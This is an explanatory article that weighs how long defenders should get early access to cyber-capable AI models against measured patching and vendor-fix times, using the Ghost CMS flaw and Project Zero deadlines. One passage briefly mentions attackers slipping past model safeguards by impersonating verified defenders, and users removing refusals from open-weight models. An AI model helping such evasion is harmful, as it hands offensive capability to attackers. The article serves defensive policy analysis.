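# How long defenders should have cyber-capable AI models first, judged by real patching speeds

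## What a defender-first access window is

A defender-first access window is a period in which selected defenders, but not the public, can use an AI model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. AI companies opened several such windows in 2026, once their general-purpose models could do work on code that had previously required a skilled specialist. The leading example is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic predicted in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people not committed to using them safely. OpenAI made much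 the same case in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

The arrangement borrows from how security researchers handle single flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, so that a fix exists before criminals learn of the flaw. This gives defenders an advantage in information, whereas early access to a model gives them an advantage in capability, as Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Defenders gain that advantage only if they alone get early access. If the developer gives the model to everybody, attackers improve too, and if it gives the model to nobody, both sides stay where they were.

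That distance is worth something only if defenders turn it into fixes on real machines before attackers catch up.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Ghost is an open-source program for running blogs, newsletters and online magazines. Its core team hosts some customers' sites on a service called Ghost(Pro), and other owners run the program on their own servers. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to look for flaws in Ghost. Claude found one that let anyone visiting a Ghost site read its database without logging in, including the secret key that gives control over the site's articles. The flaw affected every version from 3.24.0 to 6.19.0, according to OSV's *GHSA-w52v-v783-gw97* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws.

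The early steps went quickly. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, the public record of the finding, dates the discovery to 15 February. Carlini confirmed the flaw by hand and tried writing a patch. The same day, he sent the project's maintainers (the people who look after the code and accept or write its fixes) a description of the flaw and an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not allow. This exploit extracted the administrator's key from a test copy. The maintainers replied that day and released a patch the next.

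Shipping a fix and installing it are separate steps, and Ghost could do both only for the sites on its own hosting service, which it updated at once. It used a public advisory on 18 February, a forum post, notices inside the program and emails to site owners to urge everyone else to move to version 6.19.1.

Many of them did nothing. On 7 May, eighty days after the patch, XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, noticed malicious code at the bottom of articles on a client's Ghost site. XLab then searched for other infected sites. Its report, *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks*, says it had confirmed 156 infected domains by 10 May and more than 700 by 17 May. At least two groups of attackers were at work, sometimes overwriting each other's code. Most of the owners XLab contacted never answered. The attacks may well have started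 less than eighty days after the patch, since XLab connected one of the groups to a break-in that others had described on 23 April.

Updating late did not undo the damage, either. Sarisky, in *If you are on Ghost &lt; 6.19.1, you REALLY need to update*, warned on Ghost's forum that the new version prevents further theft of the key but does not cancel a key an attacker already holds. One owner in the same thread reported a second infection after upgrading and changing user tokens. Defenders therefore benefit fully from the update only if they install it before an attacker's first visit.

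Ghost was close to a best case for every step up to the release of the fix. The report came with a working demonstration, the maintainers answered within hours, and the fix took a few dozen lines of code. One case cannot establish how long these steps usually take, but it shows that a project can release a fix within two days and hundreds of sites can still be vulnerable months later.

### The attacker's shorter path

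Landolt and colleagues compare the defender's tasks with the attacker's. The defender has to detect the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to detect the flaw, write an exploit and use it. Attackers don't have to check that their code leaves the customer's other software working or persuade thousands of users to run an update, and they need only one working exploit and one unpatched machine.

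Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch instead of searching for it themselves. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions, known as diffing, often reveals the flaw. Diffing closed software takes some skill because attackers have to compare compiled files, but open-source projects publish the comparison themselves. For example, the public record of the Ghost fix shows which file changed, with the old lines beside the new ones. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch, but attackers can still study the patch itself, which has to be released before people can install it.

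Attackers have fewer steps to complete. The attackers who compromised the Ghost sites had to scan for vulnerable sites, steal each key, rewrite the articles and set up a fake "verify you are human" page that tricked visitors into installing malware. XLab describes the operation as highly automated. Ordinary scripts can do all of this, so keeping an advanced AI model away from these attackers would probably not have protected the 700 sites. Early access for defenders helps with the part of the problem that depends on skill, but it does little when a site's owner never updates.

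### Terms for a flaw's public life

Until Ghost's maintainers released their patch, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning it had no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know of the flaw. After the release, it was an N-day on every site still running the old version, meaning a fix existed but the site had not installed it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given system. It was close to zero on Ghost(Pro) and weeks or months on many of the sites that XLab listed.

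Sources define "zero-day" differently, so their counts may not be comparable. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses the term only for flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the public learned of them. By that definition, the Ghost flaw was not a zero-day, because as far as anyone knows a friendly researcher found it first.

Coordinated disclosure is the practice that Carlini followed: tell the maker privately, and publish after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The deadline exists because a maker under no pressure may leave the hole open indefinitely. Anthropic is about to shorten its own. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports from 1 January 2027 onwards will carry a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with seven days for any flaw that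 attackers are already using. When several parties need to prepare at once, they may agree on an embargo, a promise to keep the flaw secret until a set date. (Landolt and colleagues use "embargo" for something else, a developer's decision to keep a model from everyone.)

Two public lists make it possible to track flaws through all this. A CVE identifies one known flaw so that many parties can discuss and share information about it, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. The Ghost flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-26980. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is much shorter and lists flaws that attackers have used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains it and has tied federal agencies' patching duties to it. In June 2026, CISA (2026) revised those duties, ordering agencies to fix high-risk flaws fast and letting them put off the others.

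A flaw in the Linux kernel, nicknamed Copy Fail, passed through nearly all of these stages in under six weeks. Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431* lists a private report on 23 March 2026, a fix in the kernel's main source code on 1 April, a CVE on 22 April, a public announcement on 29 April, and an entry in CISA's KEV catalogue on 1 May. Anyone reading kernel changes could therefore see the fix four weeks before the announcement. Most people get the kernel through a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to prepare its own update, and some major distributions had not yet shipped one when Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* appeared. The "shipped" stage can therefore happen twice, once for the kernel and once for the distribution, with a delay each time.

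### Staged access, and why nobody can release only the defensive half

Staged access means releasing a model or its capabilities to different groups at different times or with different restrictions. A defender-first window is a form of staged access in which defenders get access first. The stages can use the same model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: a default version with standard safeguards, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. Anthropic also moved to three tiers in October 2026. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places the interesting choices between making a model fully public and limiting it to a small closed group.

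Developers can't simply release the defensive skills and withhold the offensive ones, because for much of the work they are the same skills. Carlini's program proved to Ghost's maintainers that the flaw was real, but running it against someone else's site would have been an attack. OpenAI's example of defensive work is building a demonstration exploit for a published flaw to check that the fix holds. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which suggests that a developer could not remove the skill without making the model a worse programmer. The two uses differ in whether the user has permission, which is rarely visible in the code, so developers rely on checking who the user is.

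The overlap does not extend to the defender's last step. A model can help write and test a patch, but whoever runs the affected server still has to install it.

### How a window ends

A developer can end the window by releasing the model without restrictions. Every attacker with an account then has the same access the selected defenders had, but the developer picks the date and can warn people in advance.

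Releasing a model with safeguards only partly ends the access window. Safeguards are measures, such as classifiers that block requests, meant to stop a released model from giving dangerous help. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to eventually offer models of that class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. The better the blocking works, the more of their lead defenders keep after such a release. Attackers who get around the safeguards, or who pass for defenders during verification, have the full capability. Safeguards also block honest defenders, so a company may keep special access tiers for them long after the general release.

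Finally, the window can end when a comparable model appears elsewhere, which the developer cannot control. That model might be a competitor's product, an open-weight model, or a system that a government has secretly built. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it beyond its maker's control, and a capable user can remove its refusals. With a secret government system, the window looks intact because the chosen defenders have access and the public does not, but the defenders have lost their lead over that government. A state agency could catch up many months before a criminal gang does, so the same window can close at different times depending on which attackers the defenders fear.

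### One flaw and the whole stock

"Patching time" can mean two things, and arguments about early access often switch between them. It can mean the time from discovering a single flaw to fixing it on every affected system, or the time needed to fix all the flaws that a new model makes findable. Attackers and defenders search the same stock of flaws, as Mosk stresses, so fixing one quickly helps little if a thousand others remain.

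When Anthropic tested Claude on the Firefox browser, Claude found possible bugs faster than researchers could check them. The researchers validated one bug, had two colleagues validate it again, and filed a report with a proposed patch. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Many crashes turn out to be harmless, but someone has to check each one.

A rough formula separates the two quantities:

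T = S / (c − n) + L

Here S is the number of findable flaws at the start, c is the number the slowest step can clear each week, n is the number new code adds each week, and L is the time a finished fix takes to reach the systems that need it. In an invented example, there are 2,000 flaws at the start, the slowest step clears 60 a week, new code adds 10 a week, and a finished fix takes 12 weeks to reach those systems. Clearing the stock takes 40 weeks, and the last fix takes another 12 to arrive, for a total of one year. If new flaws arrive as fast as people clear old ones, the stock never runs out.

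The two terms need different remedies. Installation delays largely overlap, because one update can carry fifty fixes. Human reviews of candidates don't overlap this way, and Anthropic (2026) identifies review as the step that limits the pace on its disclosure dashboard. More reviewers would shorten only the first term, while automatic updates would shorten only L. Past some point, adding reviewers would also just shift the delay to volunteer maintainers, who would have more reports than they can fix.

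The formula is too strict because it requires defenders to fix every flaw, when they only need to fix those that attackers would find and could use. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first therefore makes defenders safer early. The formula is also too lenient because it treats S as constant, although a stronger model next year will make more flaws findable.

### The question in testable form

Suppose that defenders receive a model today and that attackers get a comparable one after W days. For a flaw that nobody knew about beforehand, a given system is safe if

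find + confirm + report + fix + ship + install < W + a

where a is the time that attackers, once equipped, need to find the flaw and build a working exploit. Time in a queue counts. A flaw that waits five months for a reviewer has used up five months of the window before anybody starts on the fix.

A second condition is that the system's owner must install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Once the patch is visible, attackers can work from it with the tools they already have, however many days of the window remain. The owners of the 700 Ghost sites did not patch in time. The window helps here only if it keeps attackers' tools weaker, and only to that extent.

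Neither condition has a single answer, because owners differ so much. A window of two days would have covered Ghost(Pro), but even eighty days would have been too short for many owners who ran their own servers. The useful result is therefore the percentage of systems that satisfy both conditions for a given W. It also matters which systems these are. Nearly half of the infected domains in XLab's count were personal blogs, which deserve less weight than a hospital's network. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should release open-weight models, similarly proposes that anyone who claims that restricting a model gains time should name the populations affected, list the substitutes each could turn to, and state what protection defenders can deploy and on what schedule. One such claim, which patching records could disprove, would be "Three months is enough for 90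 per cent of internet-facing mail servers to install fixes for the critical flaws found in the first month."

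## Measurements of how long organisations take to install patches

Installing a patch is the defender's last step, and security companies measure how long it takes with vulnerability scanners, which check an organisation's machines for software with known flaws. A scanner that runs regularly records when a flaw first shows up on a machine and when it disappears. The largest recent collection of these records appears in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of break-ins. Attackers used a software flaw to start 31 per cent of the breaches in the study, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, which made flaws the most common way in.

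### How many flaws organisations finish patching

The breaches in the study date from November 2024 to October 2025. The patching figures come from separate scanner records covering more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon counted every flaw, however old, that the scanners found and that was in the KEV catalogue by the end of 2025.

The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully patched 26 per cent of their KEV flaws, down from 38 per cent, and left 16 per cent entirely unpatched, up from 12 per cent. They patched the remaining 58 per cent on only some machines. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

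"Fully" is a strict standard, because a company that updates 999 of its 1,000 laptops has only partly patched the flaw, and it may have a sound reason for leaving the last one alone. The 43 days also cover only the flaws that organisations finished patching. If they finished 26 per cent, more than half were still open somewhere when the records ended, so the median time for all flaws cannot yet be calculated. Treating 43 days as the time it takes to eliminate half of all flaws is therefore far too optimistic.

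The choice of organisations and flaws probably also makes patching look faster than it usually is. Organisations that pay for a scanner know what they have to patch, unlike many of the bloggers who ran their own copies of Ghost. Organisations also have the most reason to fix KEV flaws, because attackers are known to use them, so ordinary flaws presumably wait longer. The records end before AI companies opened the access programmes of 2026. Those programmes could lengthen the queue by adding flaws or shorten it by automating some of the work, and data from 2025 cannot show which effect is larger.

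### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve is a graph of the share of flaws still unpatched after each number of days. An analyst counts the days from the same event for every instance of a flaw (one flaw on one machine), then calculates the share still unpatched at each later date. The method comes from medicine, where it is used to track how many patients are still alive. Its main advantage is that it includes the machines that nobody has patched yet, which matter most and which an average of patching times has to leave out.

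The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records for such a curve, covering 2022 to 2025. In 2025, 35 per cent of KEV instances were still open on day 28, compared with 27 per cent in 2024. The curve then flattened at about 9 per cent. Those remaining instances number about 47 million, and on the current trajectory nobody will fix them soon.

The drop from 2024 to 2025 looks less dramatic over a longer period. Verizon counts 68.7 million instances in 2022, of which 31 million (45 per cent) were still open on day 28. Patching therefore got much faster for two years and then slowed to roughly its 2023 speed.

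Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that patching time is measured from when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue, which can be well after the fix appears. The gap was a month for Copy Fail, so a company that updated a week after the listing would appear to have patched in a week, although attackers had been able to read the fix for 37 days. Some organisations patch before the listing, which biases the measure in the opposite direction. This happened in 12 per cent of instances in 2025, down from 17 per cent in 2024.

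Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives more points on the 2025 curve. By its count, 85 per cent of instances were open at the moment of listing, 63 per cent a week later, 33 per cent after 21 days and 12 per cent after 90. (These figures rest on 473 million closed records and Verizon's on 527 million instances, so the two series don't quite match.)

These points supply the "install" term for the defender-first window. Allowing four weeks for installation covers about two thirds of the instances, and allowing three months covers about 88 per cent. Extending the window further adds very little coverage. In the previous section's example, three months is enough for 90 per cent of mail servers. That would narrowly fail if mail servers were patched as quickly as the average machine here, and servers tend to be patched more slowly than average.

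### Why nine days and 43 days can both be right

Abbasi also reports that the median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days. That figure covers one flaw on one machine, while Verizon's 43 days covers one flaw across an entire organisation, until the last machine has the patch.

A little probability shows how large the gap can get. Suppose that each machine has a chance p of being up to date by a given day, and that an organisation has N machines which behave independently. The chance that all of them are up to date is

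P(all patched) = p^N

For an organisation with ten machines, this reaches one half only when p is about 0.93. The median time for such organisations to finish patching is therefore the time by which about 93 per cent of all machines are patched.

The same formula helps explain why so few organisations finish patching. If 9 per cent of machines never get the patch, p never exceeds 0.91, and the chance that all ten machines get it is 0.91^10, or 39 per cent. With a hundred machines, the chance is less than one in ten thousand. Real machines are not independent, because one update tool often serves all of them, so the actual chance falls less steeply as the number of machines grows. Still, a 26 per cent completion rate among organisations is consistent with 9 per cent of machines never being patched.

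The right measure depends on the attack. The share of machines still unpatched is the one to use for a criminal who wants to send spam from a thousand machines and doesn't care which. An intruder targeting one particular hospital may need only a single forgotten server, so the 43 days (or the 74 per cent of flaws that organisations never finished patching) are better measures of the risk.

### The last tenth

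A median is the point where a survival curve crosses 50 per cent, so it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Two companies could both have a median of 9 days even if one finishes patching on day 20 and the other leaves a tenth of its machines unpatched for years.

The mean does depend on the tail. If S(t) is the share still open after t days, the mean time open is the area under the curve:

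mean = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 onwards

Qualys gives the example of Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines when the flaw became public in 2022. Of these, 57 per cent were still vulnerable after 14 days and 42 per cent after 23 days. About 65 machines remained vulnerable on day 91 and 15 after a year. Adding up the days each machine stayed vulnerable gives 6,200 machine-days of exposure up to day 23 and 14,600 after it. That is an average of 52 days per machine, close to the mean of 55 that Qualys reports.

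Seventy per cent of the exposure after disclosure came when most machines already had the patch. Halving exposure in the first 23 days would have removed 15 per cent of the total, while halving it after that would have removed 35 per cent. A company may therefore gain more by finding and patching forgotten machines than by patching the others even faster.

Some open instances cannot be exploited, however. A firewall may block the attack, the vulnerable feature may be switched off, or the machine may be on an isolated network. Qualys makes this point itself, partly because it sells a product that tests for such cases. Scanner data, including the count of 47 million instances in the tail, therefore overstate how many machines an attacker could take over.

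### From laptops to routers

A single curve for all machines hides large differences in patching speed. Software that updates itself is among the fastest to be patched, because the maker of a browser or phone sends out the new version and the owner at most has to restart. Scanner records mainly cover company equipment, so they contain little data on phones and browsers at home. The nearest figure is for office computers and the programs on them, which have a median patching time consistently under 14 days in Qualys' records, even for flaws with more than 12 million instances.

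Cloud services can be faster still, because one operator updates the software for every customer at once, as Ghost(Pro) did. The parts that customers control are still slow to fix. In the cloud accounts of suppliers that Verizon examined, it took about a month to resolve half of the problems with multi-factor login, and almost eight months to resolve half of those with weak passwords and excessive permissions. An attacker can get in through either kind of problem, although neither is a missing patch.

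Servers and network equipment take much longer. The table gives examples from Qualys, in days from the flaw's publication or detection to closure.

| System | Flaw | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows directory servers | AD DS (2022) | 13 | 55 |
| Windows print service | SpoolFool (2022) | 13 | 62 |
| Java web applications | Spring4Shell (2022) | 49 | 266 |
| Software build servers | Jenkins (2024) | 63 | 146 |
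| F5 network traffic managers | BIG-IP (2022) | 82 | 188 |
| Backup servers | Veeam (2023) | 116 | 196 |
| Business application servers | Oracle WebLogic (2023) | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco routers and switches | IOS XE (2023) | 232 | 263 |

The mean patching time for Spring4Shell is more than five times the median, because some installations took far longer than most. For the Cisco flaw, the median is 232 days. Administrators can't restart a router or an application server whenever they like, because other systems depend on it. They have to book a maintenance period and often install the update by hand.

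These examples come from 52 flaws that Qualys chose because it knew their full attack history. Famous flaws are overrepresented, and these should if anything have received more attention than most. The set also contains few flaws from the last year or two, so the exact day counts are less reliable for 2026 than the ranking of systems.

Systems that are slow to be patched matter out of proportion to their number because they include firewalls, VPN gateways and similar edge devices, which face the internet and lead straight into the internal network. A window long enough to patch laptops would give these devices little protection.

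### Hospitals, factories and products without support

Average times to fix flaws vary less between sectors than between device types. The *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report*, from the security-testing company Edgescan, compares 14 sectors by mean time to remediate, the average number of days from finding a flaw to confirming the fix. Software companies were fastest, at about 53 days, and construction companies were slowest, at 123. The other twelve sectors, including medical organisations, government and banking, averaged between 56 and 110 days.

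Across all sectors, serious flaws took a mean of 54.8 days to fix in applications and 39 days in devices and networks. Almost every sector average is higher than both, so the sector table must cover a different set of flaws, perhaps including less serious ones. The application figure also includes time spent writing patches as well as installing them, because many of the flaws that Edgescan finds are in a client's own website, which the client's programmers have to fix themselves.

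Four years earlier, Data Centre Solutions' *Patchy patch mamagement?* (2022) reported that Edgescan had measured a mean of 60 days to fix critical flaws across all layers. The categories have changed since, so the apparent improvement may not be real, but the order of magnitude is the same.

The medical average is of little use for judging how quickly hospitals patch the machines people worry about most, such as infusion pumps. It comes from a company that tests websites and networks, so it mostly covers systems like hospital websites, which are very different to patch. Verizon found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 20 per cent of healthcare breaches, compared with 38 per cent in manufacturing. This doesn't show that hospitals patch better, because the share also depends on how often attackers succeed by other routes, such as phishing.

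Evidence is scarcest for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, pipelines and factories. Verizon considers its data on incidents involving them too sparse for detailed analysis, but it did count unsupported devices near those systems. Between June and October 2025, its internet scans found 45,000 to 50,000 wireless modems that were no longer supported by their maker and had management pages anyone online could reach. Mining companies and utilities use modems like these to connect remote sensors, and attackers use them as relays for other attacks.

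A newly found flaw in such a device will normally never get a patch, so no window can be long enough for the owner to fix it. The owner has to replace the device or cut it off from the rest of the network. Unsupported software is common in ordinary companies as well. Of the serious flaws Edgescan found in internal web applications, 18.5 per cent involved outdated or unmaintained components.

### How many flaws an organisation can fix

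Verizon attributes the 2025 decline to organisations having more to patch than they had the capacity to handle. Qualys goes further, describing a "human ceiling" that adding staff cannot raise. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* makes a similar argument in economic terms, that reports of flaws are multiplying while productivity in fixing them stays flat.

The figures show that patching grew more slowly than the load, which is a weaker claim than a hard ceiling on output. In 2024, organisations closed 73 per cent of 296 million KEV instances by day 28, or about 216 million. In 2025 they closed 65 per cent of 527 million, or about 343 million. Output within four weeks therefore rose by 59 per cent in a year, whereas a hard ceiling would have kept it flat. The share closed fell because the load rose by 78 per cent.

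Instances are also a poor measure of work, because one automatic update can close ten thousand of them overnight, while a single router may take an engineer a whole evening. It is also unclear how much of the growth reflects more work per organisation. Verizon says the number of organisations in the data hardly changed from year to year, whereas Qualys attributes the growth partly to broader coverage of organisations. A shift towards flaws in systems that are slow to patch, such as servers, could also have worsened the curve without any shortage of staff.

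Qualys counts 473 million closures in 2025 across more than 10,000 organisations, or at most about 3,900 a month for the average organisation. Large companies dominate that average. The count is much smaller when it covers only distinct flaws. A median organisation that had 16 KEV flaws and fully patched the usual 26 per cent would have finished about four of them. Edgescan found that companies with more than 1,000 employees had not fixed 37 per cent of the flaws discovered over twelve months.

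Organisations choose which flaws to fix first, and they could choose better. Edgescan sorted serious flaws by a public score that estimates the chance of an attack. Flaws with a chance above 70 per cent took a mean of 134 days to fix, against 210 days for those below 10 per cent. Fixing the likelier targets sooner is right, but 134 days is a long time to leave open a flaw that attackers will probably use. Edgescan attributes the delay to many companies still ranking flaws by how much damage they could do, as compliance rules often require.

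In principle, organisations could manage the task by choosing well which flaws to patch first. Of the 48,172 flaws published in 2025, Qualys counts only 357, or 0.74 per cent, that attackers could exploit remotely and had exploited, and that had working exploit code. But Qualys made this count afterwards, and the low number depends on attackers having limited time. Verizon warns that automated exploit writing could change that. If attackers had been able to use 5 per cent of the flaws published in 2025, the urgent list would have had about 2,400 entries.

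The capacity argument also applies to the access programmes, because the flaws they find join the same queue. Verizon advises organisations to prepare for a large number of patches from AI-assisted discovery. These patches add less work if they arrive together in one update, whereas fixes for fifty different server products could require fifty maintenance periods.

### Whether deadlines speed patching

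The US government has tried to shorten the delay through CISA's binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must obey. Directive 19-02 covered flaws in internet-facing systems, and directive 22-01 set a deadline for each flaw in the KEV catalogue.

One case suggests that a deadline alone achieves little. In April 2024, CISA listed a flaw in Cisco edge devices that spies were already using, and gave federal agencies seven days to fix it. Tenable (2025) found in its own scanner records that the government sector took 116 days on average, and that education, energy and transport took longest. This is not a clean test of compliance, because Tenable's "government" category may include state, local and foreign bodies to which the deadline did not apply. A few very late offices could also have raised the average while most agencies met the deadline.

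The wider record also doesn't settle whether Directive 22-01 speeds up patching. The directive was in force throughout the four years of the Qualys data, yet patching first sped up and then slowed down. The share of KEV instances still open after a week stayed between 60 and 70 per cent, and Verizon notes that mandates barely changed it. But most organisations in those records are presumably not federal agencies. A proper test would compare agencies with similar organisations outside government, on the same flaws, before and after a deadline took effect.

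In June 2026, CISA replaced both with a revision, directive 26-04, under which agencies no longer treat every KEV flaw alike (Tenable, 2026). CyberScoop, a news site, lists the four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether it would give them control of the system, and whether they are already using the flaw. Depending on the combination, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch, or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*.

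CISA's reasons for the rules included AI's effect on the number of flaws found and on the time left to fix them, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. The agency encouraged organisations outside government to adopt similar rules. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring matching rules from 7 December 2026.

The new criteria suit AI-found flaws better than the old ones. Directive 22-01 set no deadline for fixing a flaw until attackers had used it, even if a friendly researcher had found it first. Three of the four new criteria can apply before any attack. Agencies can also postpone fixing the less dangerous flaws, which frees some of the capacity they need to meet short deadlines.

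It is unclear whether agencies can meet the shortest deadline, which is three days. In every year since 2022, organisations in the Qualys data still had most of their KEV instances open after more than twice that time.

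## How long vendors and maintainers take to write fixes

Installation deadlines, whether three days or sixty, start only once a patch exists. Vendors write the patches for commercial software, and maintainers write them for open-source projects.

### From report to release

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) describes the stages of writing a fix. Silvanovich is a member of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and reports them to its makers.

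The work starts with triage, in which someone reproduces the reported flaw, judges how serious it is and assigns it to a developer. Reports of AI-found flaws tend to overstate severity, which makes triage harder because maintainers have to sort the reports again themselves. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looks at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own code, but they are also better than a model at judging whether an attacker can reach the faulty part.

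A developer then writes the fix, a colleague reviews it, and testers check that it closes the hole without breaking anything else. How serious a mistake is depends on the product. If an update breaks a phone app, users can install the next version from the app store, but if it breaks the phone itself, the phone may be unable to receive the correction, and the owner has to send it back. Vendors therefore often release updates to a few users first and watch for problems.

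Customers run older versions with different code, so developers usually have to backport a fix, adapting it to each version they support and testing it again. Companies that build the developers' code into their own products have to do the same, as the Linux distributions did with Copy Fail. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the resulting delay the "upstream patch gap".

In an emergency, vendors can usually triage a flaw and write a fix quickly, so testing and delivery limit how fast they can respond. Some vendors prepare by building in switches that let them turn off features remotely. Apple used one in 2019 to turn off group calls in FaceTime after a flaw let callers eavesdrop. Vendors can test the software with the feature off in advance, so they don't have to ship untested code. This only works for features that users can do without for a while.

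### The 90-day deadline

For more than a decade, Google's researchers reported flaws privately and let the vendor decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, was giving vendors a fixed deadline of 45 days as early as 2002. Project Zero settled on 90 days, after which it would publish the details even if there was no fix.

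Project Zero has adjusted its 90-day rule several times since. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that, after exposing unfixed flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. In 2020 it began a trial of waiting the full 90 days even when the fix came early. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* says this was partly to encourage more thorough fixes. A year later, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave users 30 days to install a patch before the details were published, so if a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, the details would come out on day 77. Flaws that attackers were already using had a seven-day deadline.

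By July 2025 Project Zero had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that stayed private for 216 days.

That month, the team also began announcing each flaw report within about a week of making it. The announcement named the vendor, the product and the deadline but gave no technical details. The team wanted to warn companies downstream that a fix was coming. Willis argued that this would not help attackers, since everyone knows complex software has flaws. His argument was stronger when searching a product for flaws took a specialist months. An attacker with a capable model could use the announcement as a hint about where to search.

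### How long vendors have taken

Schoen (2022) published the best-known figures on how quickly vendors fix flaws. The figures cover flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021 and that vendors had since fixed.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 9 | 46 |
| Adobe | 19 | 15 | 65 |
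| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Samsung | 10 | 8 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 109 |
| Others | 55 | 48 | 44 |
| All | 346 | 294 | 61 |

The overall average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Release schedules explain some of the differences between vendors. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly patch day slowed its fixes. Oracle was releasing patches only once a quarter. It has since moved to monthly releases because AI is finding flaws faster, according to The Next Web.

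These samples are small and probably make vendors look faster than they usually are. Vendors know that Project Zero's reports are reliable and that it will publish on time, so they may handle its reports before anyone else's. The newest comparable figures cover 1,927 flaws from February 2015 to July 2025. Vendors fixed about 85 per cent of them within 90 days, the same share as in Schoen's data, and another 12 per cent in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 3 per cent without a patch. It doesn't split these totals by vendor or give an average time, so we can't tell from them whether vendors kept getting faster after 2021.

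Patching times can be measured in more detail for open-source browsers, because outsiders can see when a fix enters the code and when users get it. Across 75 flaws in Chrome, Firefox and WebKit (the engine behind Apple's Safari), the fix took an average of 8.8 days to appear in the public code and another 37.3 days to be released. WebKit had the longest gap between public fix and release, at 61 days. During this gap, anyone could study the fix in the code, but ordinary users couldn't yet install it. Firefox's developers hold security fixes back from the public code to keep the gap short.

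Triage and writing therefore took about a fifth of the total time. Even if an AI model had produced all of these fixes instantly, the average would have dropped only from 46 days to 37.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Project Zero gave up its 90+30 policy on 13 November 2026. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It also dropped the grace period and the separate 30 days for installation. The new rule rewards early fixes much more than the old one did, because a vendor that patches on day 10 now has 80 days before the details appear instead of 30, while one that patches on day 89 has only one. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

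Silvanovich gives several reasons, all connected with AI. Attackers are more likely to find the same flaw on their own, and they can work out a flaw from its patch so fast that withholding the details achieves little. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer discuss with each vendor whether each flaw counts as fixed.

Thirty days is a demanding target. Among the vendors Schoen named, only Linux averaged less than 30 days, although Chrome on its own averaged 29.9. In 2021 Apple averaged 64 days and Microsoft 76, so both would have to more than halve their averages to meet the target.

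Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose flaws they were still fixing, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The gradual schedule is meant to address both problems. Vendors also warned that developers would put reports with a deadline ahead of more serious reports without one, which a gradual schedule does not prevent.

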